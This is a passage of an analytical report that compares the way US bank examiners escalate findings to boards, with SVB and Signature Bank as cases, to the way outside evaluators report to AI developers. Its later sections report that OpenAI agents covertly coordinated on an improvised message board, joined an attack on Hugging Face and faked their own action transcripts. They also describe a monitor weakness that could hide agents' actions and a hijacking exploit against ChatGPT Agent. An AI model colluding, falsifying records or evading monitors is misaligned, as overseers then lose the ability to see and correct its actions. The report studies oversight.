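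### Checking, closing and escalating

OCC examiners normally assess a bank's progress on each MRA every quarter, looking at what managers have done and how the board is supervising them. Under the manual, the board should hold management accountable for the problem, direct managers to correct it in good time, and monitor whether the correction works. Examiners must also send the board a written summary of what they found when they checked the correction.

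In this check, which the OCC calls validation, examiners confirm that the bank took the promised action and that the action works. If the bank's internal audit department has a satisfactory rating and has already tested the fix, examiners must rely substantially on its work. Otherwise they test the fix themselves. The Federal Reserve has a similar rule. Bank directors have a practical reason to fund a good audit department, because weak auditors can keep a finding open longer.

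The OCC closes the MRA once the repair has passed. If the bank misses its deadline, or its repair doesn't work, the MRA becomes past due. The bank can ask for more time, but only in writing and before the deadline. If the examiners agree, they must record why. These records show delays, so a director can ask for a list of past-due findings without knowing anything about their subjects.

If a bank leaves a problem uncorrected, the agencies can lower its rating. The usual system, CAMELS, rates banks from 1 (the best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can make it harder for a bank to expand or buy competitors, which gives directors a reason to care about even technical problems, such as those in valuation procedures.

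The agencies can also take enforcement action. Informal agreements usually stay confidential, while formal orders are legally binding and generally public. In serious cases the agencies can penalise directors personally. Before the OCC moves an MRA into an order, its examiners must be satisfied that the order adequately covers the problem. Jones Day notes that the OCC may now end an order after "substantial compliance", meaning the bank has met the essential requirements even if minor technical ones remain.

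### Should findings go to directors or managers?

The agencies have disagreed for years about how much boards should have to do about examiners' findings. Directors need little time to read a finding sent for their information, but much more if they must direct the correction, approve each step and answer for it.

In a 2008 letter, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to say whether directors must act themselves or could delegate the work while remaining accountable for it. SR 13-13 replaced that letter in 2013. Its standard wording for a finding is that the board, a senior committee of the board "or banking organization is required to" do something. An examiner can therefore ask the organisation as a whole to act. But the board or its committee still receives the report, and the board must still reply in writing. Management does the daily work of correcting the problem.

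SR 13-13 also abolished observations as a separate category so that directors could concentrate on real deficiencies. The change may have had the opposite effect. The law firm Fredrikson (2026) argues that examiners who found a minor weakness then had to issue an MRA or let the weakness grow, and that this very likely increased the number of MRAs. Examiners did have a third option, which was to mention minor points in the text of a report, but they had to issue an MRA or an MRIA whenever they expected the bank to act.

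In 2017, boards had to review and sign off on management's compliance with every finding. The Federal Reserve conceded that this was "almost surely distracting", since a large bank could have 100 or more findings open at once. Its *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) called for sending most MRAs and MRIAs to senior management for correction. According to Banking Exchange's *Reconsidering regulatory warnings*, examiners would still ask the board to act if the problem lay in the bank's corporate governance or if senior managers had failed to take appropriate action.

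The Federal Reserve finished only part of this reform. In February 2021 it issued *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (SR 21-3), which applies to large financial institutions. Under the guidance, effective boards set the bank's strategy and the amount of risk it may take, tell managers what information they need, hold them accountable, support the independence of risk management and internal audit, and keep capable people on the board. The guidance leaves most daily and operational decisions to senior management.

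The Federal Reserve also reviewed 27 older letters that set expectations for boards. It revised 12, made nine inactive and kept six unchanged, according to Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021). Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance for large financial institutions* (2021) finds a clear trend in these changes towards fewer tasks for directors. SR 21-3 changed how examiners judge a board, but in July 2026 the Federal Reserve was still publishing SR 13-13, which determines who receives their findings, with its 2013 wording. The proposal to address most findings to management therefore apparently never became its general rule.

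The case for sparing directors a review of every finding is partly about time. A board with 100 open findings that spent five minutes on each at every meeting would need more than eight hours per meeting, on top of the time for strategy, pay and the accounts. Directors would probably approve most of the repairs without thinking about them, and might overlook the one that mattered. Directors who approve the details of a repair also can't easily criticise the plan later.

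However, directors can't hold managers accountable for findings they haven't seen. The Federal Reserve accepted part of this argument in SR 13-13, which says that directors may not fix problems themselves but must know about significant ones and are ultimately accountable for the bank. The 2017 exception for managers who fail to act has a related weakness, because it would involve directors only after a failure they might have prevented by asking about the first missed deadline.

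More recent figures weaken the argument about time. At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had 121 MRAs and MRIAs open at the eight largest US banking groups. That is about 15 per group, which a board can read in an evening if each runs to two pages. The Federal Reserve had another 162 open at 16 other large US banking organisations, or about ten each, and 1,007 at the 3,316 smallest, or fewer than one for every three. These counts leave out findings by the OCC and the FDIC, and some groups will have far more than the average.

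Most of the burden on directors in 2017 seems to have come from signing off on every repair, and an agency can drop that requirement while still showing them the findings. The board could receive every MRA directly from the examiners, leave the ordinary ones to management, and spend its time on those that are past due, keep recurring or concern senior executives. An AI developer could do the same with safety findings, and would probably have fewer than a large bank.

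### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025 all three agencies have reduced the number of findings that examiners may issue. On 29 October the Federal Reserve told its staff in a memo to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and documents. It also brought back non-binding observations for lesser problems, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Changes Supervisory Operating Principles*. The next day the OCC and the FDIC proposed their joint rule.

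The Federal Reserve replaced its earlier memo with one by Guynn and Williams, dated 21 April 2026 and published around the beginning of May. Examiners may now issue an MRA or MRIA about safety and soundness only if a problem has caused significant harm to the bank's financial condition, or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank didn't correct it in time. For an enforcement action based on an unsafe practice, both the probability and the harm must be "abnormal", meaning substantially higher than significant. Guynn and Williams write that a loss would clearly be significant if, for example, it left the bank less than well capitalised or drained a large amount of its cash within a short time.

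The new memo also rewards banks that find their own problems. If a bank discovers a deficiency that would justify an MRA and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally record only an observation. Managers then have less to fear from an honest internal audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* welcomes this as encouragement to fix problems early. But if managers find a serious deficiency first, directors could lose an outside warning about it and would have to hear of it from those managers or the auditors.

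The OCC and the FDIC finalised their rule on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule contains the first regulatory definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", which is a legal ground for enforcement orders. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be likely to do so if it continues, or be likely to create a material risk of loss to the fund that repays depositors when banks fail.

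The test for an MRA is easier to meet. Examiners must still find a departure from prudent standards, but it need only be one that "could reasonably be expected" to cause material harm under present or reasonably foreseeable conditions. An actual violation of a banking law can also support an MRA. In its manual, the OCC limits this to substantive violations, such as a pattern of repeated violations or misconduct by insiders. On the same day, it proposed adding the distinction between substantive and technical violations to the rule.

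The agencies had asked whether "likely" should mean, for example, 10 or 51 per cent, but they refused to set a number. A one-in-ten chance of ruin might therefore justify an MRA, but perhaps not an order. Under the rule, failing to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe practice, so a bank could in principle disregard one about a foreseeable but unlikely disaster. The agency could still lower the bank's rating, but it would need some other ground to compel the bank to act.

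In the 36 comments that the agencies received, some critics raised the related objection that examiners would no longer be able to address unlikely but very damaging risks, and that once harm was likely, it would often be too late to prevent it. Others said that poor procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that their experience didn't support this, and that the MRA test allows early warnings. They claimed, for example, that it would have permitted a finding in 2022 about Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates.

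The rule's supporters also have a reasonable case. One complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial matters and that staff spent more and more time on examiners' demands. Directors may give a finding about missing signatures the same attention as one about a shortage of cash. Fewer findings could make each one harder to ignore, although this depends on whether examiners can tell in advance which problems will become serious.

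The return of observations directly affects what directors see. In its manual, the OCC tells examiners to send observations to senior executives, and to the board only in exceptional circumstances. An observation may never appear in a report of examination, the document that directors are most likely to read. Examiners may not ask the bank for a plan or track what it does, and they may not turn an observation into an MRA solely because the bank ignored it. However, they may use the facts behind it when they set the bank's rating. Directors could therefore see the bank rated lower partly because of weaknesses that examiners had described only to executives. A board can tell management to pass on every observation, and a careful board probably would.

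The OCC and the Federal Reserve close findings sooner than they used to. They once kept many matters requiring attention (MRAs) open after the bank had fixed the problem, to see whether the fix lasted. They now tell examiners to close a finding once the fix passes testing and to issue a new one if the problem returns. In February 2026, both agencies began reviewing their open findings. The Federal Reserve said it would close or downgrade those that didn't fit its new principles, and Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) describes a similar plan at the OCC. Directors can follow a shorter list more easily, but they can no longer assume that an item was removed because the problem was fixed.

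Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. The changes at the OCC and the FDIC may last longer, because they would normally have to propose a new rule and invite comments, whereas a new head of supervision at the Federal Reserve could replace its guidance within days. Clegg warns banks not to let their controls weaken, because a later administration may reverse course.

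The procedure is a better example for AI developers than the new threshold. The agencies measure harm by the bank's own finances and the risk to the deposit insurance fund. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon would mostly harm people outside the company, and the chance of that harm may be small. Under a test copied from the banking rule, a safety team could discover such a capability and still not have to tell the board.

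### Supervisory confidentiality

A bank generally may not publish an examination report or show it to outsiders without permission. The report belongs to the agency, even though the bank's directors hold a copy. The directors may discuss it with the bank's officers and, under certain conditions, with its lawyers and auditors. The rules also cover ratings, matters requiring attention (MRAs) and correspondence about them, and disclosing any of this without permission can lead to penalties. In August 2026 the FDIC and the OCC were consulting on changes to their disclosure rules, according to ABA Banking Journal.

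The main reason for secrecy is the danger of a run. If depositors learned that examiners doubted a bank's supply of cash, they might withdraw their money and make the bank fail over a problem it could have solved. Examiners can therefore criticise a bank earlier and more bluntly in private than they could in public. Executives may also hand over embarrassing documents more readily if they expect them to stay private. Similar arguments apply to some AI safety findings, since publishing how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers.

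Secrecy also removes pressure that might help the board. Shareholders can't ask at the annual meeting why a finding is three years old. A director who loses an argument about a finding can't take it to the press, and may struggle to get a second opinion from an outside expert. Outsiders usually learn the details only after a bank has failed.

Examiners also face less scrutiny. In a comment on the joint rule, one supporter argued that broad use of MRAs had shifted decisions from public rule-making to private supervision, one bank at a time. If examiners at one agency ask for more than the law requires, or ignore a problem that colleagues elsewhere would criticise, few people can notice.

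The Federal Reserve reduces this drawback by publishing totals. Readers can see how many findings are open in each group of banks and which subjects they concern, without learning which bank has which problem. This would be harder to do for frontier AI developers, because there are so few of them that readers could often guess which company a figure referred to. Banking secrecy also differs from the secrecy around OpenAI's safety committee because, when a bank's board keeps a finding confidential, a public agency already knows about it and can check what the directors did.

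### The United Kingdom and the euro area

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the United Kingdom, periodically reviews each bank at an internal meeting and then writes to the bank's board. The letter lists the few issues that worry the PRA most and what it wants the bank to do about them. This gives directors a short, ranked view of the whole bank, which separate MRAs don't provide. But the PRA has to decide what to leave out, so directors may miss a smaller problem that later grows.

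The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Each year it reviews a bank's business model, governance, capital and liquidity, and normally ends the review with a formal decision. The bank can comment on a draft before the decision is final. The final decision sets how much capital the bank must hold above the general minimum, and can also require specific improvements. The decision is legally binding, but the bank can challenge it in court.

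The ECB can therefore require a bank to hold more capital if it finds the bank's risk controls poor, even before any loss occurs. The higher requirement leaves the bank less money for lending or dividends. Most banks' requirements are public, so investors can ask about them even though the detailed findings stay confidential. A director who can't follow a technical argument about risk controls can still ask management why the bank's requirement is higher than its competitors' and what would lower it.

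## Whether telling bank directors led to repairs

Banks repair many of the problems that examiners report to their directors, but two large US banks failed in March 2023 with serious findings still open. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mainly technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March, and Signature Bank of New York failed two days later. On 28 April the Federal Reserve and the FDIC published reviews of how they had supervised the two banks. Examiners' findings are normally confidential, so the reviews give outsiders a rare chance to see what examiners told a bank and how it responded.

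### What the evidence can establish

The Federal Reserve issued 54 findings to SVB from 2019 onward. When the bank failed, 31 were still open, so examiners had apparently closed the other 23. At Signature, the FDIC (2023) counted 19 open recommendations on commercial property lending at the end of the 2018 examination cycle and only one a year later. These closures suggest that banks respond to findings, though they might have made some of the repairs anyway.

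Two failed banks can't show how often findings lead to repairs, because a bank that fixed everything and survived has no public file. Comparing banks by their number of findings would be misleading. Examiners write the most findings at the worst-run banks, so findings would seem to make banks worse. A convincing study would compare similar banks that received different numbers of findings for a reason unrelated to how well they were run, such as a stricter examiner or an examination that the pandemic postponed.

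Even that study would measure the effect of findings in general. The board and senior managers usually learn of the same finding, so it is hard to separate the effect of telling directors from the effect of telling managers. A researcher would need to compare banks with similar problems, some where examiners told the board and others where they told only senior managers.

### What SVB's directors were not told

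SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its new deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully, and the bank invested them mainly in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw money. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after.

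Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed SVB's executives, its directors and the Fed's supervisors in his cover letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review. The review's dates and letters are hard to dispute, but its account of the supervisors needs some caution because Barr was judging his own agency and the review partly blames policies from before his time.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, management did not give the full board adequate information about the bank's risks. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own stress tests, which estimate whether it could keep paying depositors in a crisis, but management's updates did not properly highlight the shortage of ready cash until November. Managers arranged more funding, but too slowly, and switched to less cautious assumptions that made the shortfall look smaller.

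Examiners were partly responsible for how little SVB's directors knew about the bank's interest-rate risk. From 2020 onwards, they found weaknesses in how SVB managed this risk, but at first they reported them only as written advisories or spoken observations. On 15 November 2022, less than four months before the bank failed, they issued a formal finding that its interest-rate simulations were "not reliable".

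### What the directors knew and did not fix

Directors had much earlier warning about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. On 2 November 2021 examiners issued six findings on liquidity, including on the design of the stress tests and the plan for raising emergency funds. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, such findings go to the board or one of its committees, so directors should have known about the weaknesses a year before management's updates highlighted the problem. All six findings were still open 16 months after examiners issued them.

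On 31 May 2022 examiners issued three findings in the most urgent category, on the board's effectiveness, the risk management programme and internal audit. They wrote that directors had not made sure that senior managers ran risk management suited to a bank of SVB's size. On 21 July supervisors told the board that they had rated governance less than satisfactory.

The table groups the 31 findings that were open at the failure by subject.

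| Subject | Open findings | Oldest issued |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and outside suppliers | 15 | June 2019 |
| Liquidity | 6 | November 2021 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 | August 2021 |
| Money laundering and sanctions controls | 2 | June 2022 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | November 2022 |

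Fifteen of the findings had been open for more than a year, and seven of those for more than two. SVB had about three times as many open findings as its peers. Closer inspection may explain part of the gap. The Federal Reserve expanded SVB's supervisory team from about eight people to an authorised 20 in 2021, when the bank moved into the group with over $100 billion in assets.

Directors may also have read the warnings without understanding why they mattered. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another part of the review, judges that the board lacked the experience for a bank of more than $200 billion. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag behind growth. The board often treated findings as a compliance exercise. Until the end of 2022, executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk,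 so managers had little to gain personally from an expensive repair.

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* points out that SVB also changed how it measured its risks instead of reducing them. The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank. Directors at an AI developer could face the same problem if managers responded to a failed evaluation by changing the passing threshold.

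### Why supervisors did not force repairs

In late 2021, SVB's supervisors considered rating its governance "deficient". They and other Federal Reserve staff decided that they lacked enough support for the rating, because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The Federal Reserve downgraded the rating in August 2022 and wrote to the bank that an enforcement agreement, designed to hold the board and executives accountable, would follow shortly. Staff in San Francisco and Washington and at California's bank regulator worked on the agreement for more than seven months, partly because they were considering whether upcoming examinations would add to it, and it was still a draft when the bank failed.

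SVB's stress-test shortfall broke a liquidity regulation and, according to the review, should have led to an urgent finding. The bank and its supervisors instead described it as an "operational" matter.

The review found no single cause for the delays. Before changing a rating, local supervisors usually sought agreement from the Federal Reserve Board's staff in Washington, who also graded the supervisors' work. Many of those interviewed described growing pressure after 2018 to avoid burdening banks unnecessarily and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020.

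Federal Reserve staff also warned their superiors about SVB, but the Fed did not act in time. On 1 December 2022 SVB's supervisors sent senior officials a memo that identified liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. In mid-February 2023 staff briefed the Board on rising interest rates and named SVB as a bank with significant risks.

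Faster repairs might not have saved SVB. The Federal Reserve thinks better arrangements for emergency borrowing would probably not have prevented the failure, though they could have made it more orderly. Reducing the bank's exposure to rising interest rates would presumably have helped more, but examiners issued no formal finding on that until little time was left to act.

### Signature Bank

The FDIC faulted Signature's preparations for sudden withdrawals in every examination cycle from 2019 to 2022. About 90 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. One finding about emergency funding, serious enough to require the board's attention, remained unresolved from 2019 until the bank failed. When examiners gave managers a paper on the part uninsured deposits had played in two bank failures in 2008, the managers stressed how different Signature was. Signature's president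 was still rejecting examiners' concerns at noon on 10 March 2023, hours before customers tried to withdraw a fifth of all deposits.

In 2018 the directors said they wanted little liquidity risk, but examiners found that the bank kept breaching limits the board had approved. In 2021, for example, it exceeded a 10 per cent limit on the growth of deposits from cryptocurrency businesses, and responded by raising the limit to 35 per cent of total assets.

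The FDIC made it harder for directors to understand how serious the problems were. Its examiners reviewed the bank's governance in March 2022 and met with managers and several directors in May to discuss their concerns. They didn't send the written findings until January 2023, 249 days after that meeting, because the regional office first wanted to finish its overdue annual report for 2021. In that report, issued in December 2022, the FDIC still called oversight by the board and senior management satisfactory, but six weeks later it told the same directors in the governance letter that governance needed improvement.

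On 15 February two directors complained that managers had described the findings of the May meeting in milder terms than the letter did. FDIC officials maintained that they had been clear. Even if they had, directors who weren't at the meeting had no document they could use to check management's account. Managers were due to respond to the letter's most serious findings by 9 March. They asked for more time, and the bank failed before they answered.

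This delay was extreme, but half of the FDIC's 36 letters on individual reviews at Signature missed the agency's 45-day target. Poor work that needed rewriting caused some of the delays, and staff shortages made them worse. Since 2020, an average of 40 per cent of large-bank examiner posts in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff.

The FDIC rated Signature's management satisfactory until the day before the bank failed. Its review concludes that a lower rating would have been prudent from the second half of 2021 and would have given it grounds to consider enforcement action. Earlier enforcement might not have prevented the failure, because the immediate cause was panic after SVB's collapse, but the FDIC considers poor management the root cause. A separate review by the contractor Cotton for the FDIC's inspector general (FDIC OIG, 2023) made six recommendations, partly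 to help supervisors act before problems become severe. The FDIC accepted all of them.

### How the Federal Reserve checks repairs

Supervisors still took months to check some repairs after 2023, according to *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up*, published by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General on 22 July 2026. Its staff examined 15 findings at 13 large institutions. They chose the cases by judgement and covered only three of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, so the results don't describe large banks in general.

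Six of the 15 findings came from horizontal reviews, in which examiners compare the same practice at several banks. Supervisors closed one about six weeks after the bank submitted evidence of its repair. They took several months to close the other five, mainly because they waited for the next annual review. The banks may have caused part of the delay, since supervisors often had to ask them for more information. The other nine findings came from examinations of single banks. Six of these were still open, and there was no pattern in how long the other three took to close.

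During such a delay, a bank may not know that its repair has failed, and a board still sees problems on its list that the bank has already fixed. The Federal Reserve also had difficulty measuring these delays. When a senior officer asked how long supervisors took to check repairs, staff had to collect the figures by hand.

The inspector general made no recommendations, because the Federal Reserve had told supervisors in October 2025 to leave the testing of most repairs to banks' own auditors. Supervisors review those audit departments about every three years, which the inspector general suggested might not be often enough. An audit department can deteriorate in that time, and supervisors could then close findings based on poor tests.

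### The dispute over fewer findings

Regulators have adopted a higher threshold for findings since late 2025, which has revived the argument about SVB. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, argues that findings about procedure hid the ones that mattered. SVB's open findings partly support her, since half concerned technology, data and suppliers, and only one concerned interest rates. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness similarly said that examiners had been assertive about the wrong risks and had not prioritised their findings. But the witness also said that supervisors had failed to enforce liquidity standards they knew SVB was breaking, which supports firmer enforcement.

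Examiners never looked thoroughly at interest rate risk at SVB, partly because they were busy with other things and partly because they did not consider the risk material until late 2022. Until that autumn, the bank itself expected higher rates to increase its income. Telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks would not have helped much if they had misjudged which risks were material.

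Barr and others argue that early warnings usually concern process, because the losses haven't appeared yet. The liquidity findings at both banks fit this pattern. At the end of 2021 Signature held almost $30 billion in cash, and FDIC officials thought a lower liquidity rating would have been hard to justify. A year later the bank held $6.1 billion. An examiner in 2021 could point out that emergency plans were untested, but could not easily have proved that this would cause serious harm.

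A bank with mostly uninsured deposits and no tested plan may already meet the new threshold, as its supporters can argue, but examiners would have to make that case while the bank looked healthy, and SVB's supervisors had already lost months gathering evidence. The informal comments about SVB's interest-rate risk also resemble the non-binding observations that regulators now use for lesser problems. Neither those comments nor the formal findings on liquidity led to repairs.

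Issuing more findings also has drawbacks. The Federal Reserve conceded in 2023 that tougher supervision can burden banks and hinder lending. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended a middle course in which supervisors of large banks would weigh both future risks and current financial indicators. The two failures are stronger evidence for ranking findings clearly and enforcing deadlines than for issuing fewer findings.

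### Why a lower count does not show that banks are safer

At the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve had 457 open findings at the 41 largest institutions it supervises, about 11 each. Of these, 174 were at foreign banks with large US operations. The total fell in the second half of the year. At domestic banks with less than $100 billion in assets, the number fell during 2025 to roughly its level before the 2023 failures, and it kept falling in 2026. That level is not especially reassuring, since supervisors were slow then to act on the weaknesses they saw at SVB.

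Rating upgrades also outnumbered downgrades among the smaller banks in the second half of 2025. The share of large institutions that counted as "well-managed" rose in January 2026, but the Federal Reserve had just changed the definition.

The number of open findings falls when banks fix problems. It also falls when supervisors examine less, or when they close or downgrade old findings under a new standard, as the Federal Reserve did in 2026.

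A falling count of open recommendations can be misleading. At Signature, the count fell from 88 to 42 between the 2019 and 2021 examination cycles, and the number serious enough for the board's attention fell from seven to one. Over the same period, the bank more than doubled in size without fixing its liquidity controls. The FDIC then assigned more experienced examiners, who had issued or drafted 13 findings for the board's attention by the time the bank failed. Officials suspected that the governance weaknesses had existed for years and that earlier teams had missed them.

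The Federal Reserve could make its totals more informative by publishing how many findings it closed after a tested repair, how many it downgraded and how many it dropped. When an AI developer's managers report fewer open safety findings, its directors could ask for the same breakdown and for the number of tests that staff ran.

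## What a safety report to directors should contain and who should send it

Bank examiners write to a bank's directors. Their closest counterparts at AI developers are outside evaluators, who test models and safeguards and generally write to management. They include nonprofits such as METR, firms on contract, and two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. The terms that companies and evaluators have published don't appear to give any of these evaluators a right to address directors.

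### Where outside evaluators send their findings

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and told it how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public version. The private report is presumably more useful to a director, but the company decides who reads it.

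The two government institutes test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI describes "rapid feedback loops" for fixing such problems, which suggests that the results go to engineers. That is sensible for a single software flaw, but directors would need to know if testers kept finding the same kind of flaw or if a flaw went unfixed.

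The attack on Hugging Face led to the best-documented outside finding so far. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents had also learned to fake entries in the transcripts of their own actions, and roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small fakes.

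OpenAI received a private report with over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and allowed 30 in the public version. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it points out. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether its directors received the private version.

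Even the full version would have lacked much of what directors needed. The seven questions METR and OpenAI had agreed on were mainly about what the agents did and why. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that outside investigators should trace such behaviour to its causes and judge the developer's countermeasures, work it thought could take weeks or months. A director who read the August report would have learned in detail what went wrong, but not who would fix it or by when.

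METR also acknowledged that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, its staff kept in mind that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions. This pressure would probably be weaker if a board committee invited the evaluators, who would then depend less on the goodwill of the managers whose work they examined.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not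 verified the fixes. A bank examiner would keep such a finding open until someone had tested the fixes.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised and signed

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed the evaluators' funding, access and reporting structure as unsettled.

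Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Accenture may still do the work well, but directors should know about these ties when they read a favourable report.

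Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives the evaluators more independence. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

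According to ITPro, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The table is based on the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
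| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed for such assessments |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

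Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which directors particularly need an outsider to check.

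Apollo's terms also make it a poor channel for worried employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the evaluators may disclose the refusal.

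The published terms don't seem to forbid contact with directors either, so a board committee could invite an evaluator to a meeting. Under the accord, an independent board committee is supposed to oversee external auditors' reports, although Mondaq notes that the accord doesn't specify how the committee should operate. One clause in each contract could require the evaluator to send its full report to the committee and management on the same day, and allow the evaluator to request a private meeting.

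### Supervising AI developers like banks

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its agreement with METR to stationing examiners permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison counts against Anthropic. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, he says, whereas six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents. He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up and would inevitably leave something unread.

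More staff would not give METR a bank examiner's legal powers. METR works at Anthropic under an agreement, whereas a bank can't ask its regulator to leave. Two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, made a similar point, saying that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams reports that they want a federal investigator for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence. Such a body would start work only after an accident.

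The legal scholar Peter Wills has examined supervision as a way to govern frontier developers. A supervisor has continuing access to a company's information and some discretion over what the company must correct, whereas other regulators mostly write rules and punish breaches. A supervisor could therefore respond to a new danger before anyone had written a rule about it. That discretion also lets a supervisor make unreasonable demands or become too friendly with the company.

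Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for entity-based regulation, which decides which companies to supervise by their own characteristics, such as how much they spend on AI research, instead of by the computing power used to train one of their models. OpenAI's weak test environment and Anthropic's missing filters in 2026 support this approach, because they were failures of the companies and not of one model. However, a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply might fall outside the rules. METR's periodic risk reports already assess developers as companies, but only those that volunteer.

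The analogy with banks is weakest on measurement. Supervisors and banks largely agree on how to calculate capital, so an examiner can tell directors how much is missing. There is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will sabotage research or help build a weapon. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it did not accept that the evidence supported the conclusion. Models also change within weeks, so a finding that took 45 days to reach directors, which is the FDIC's target for its letters, might describe a model the company had already replaced.

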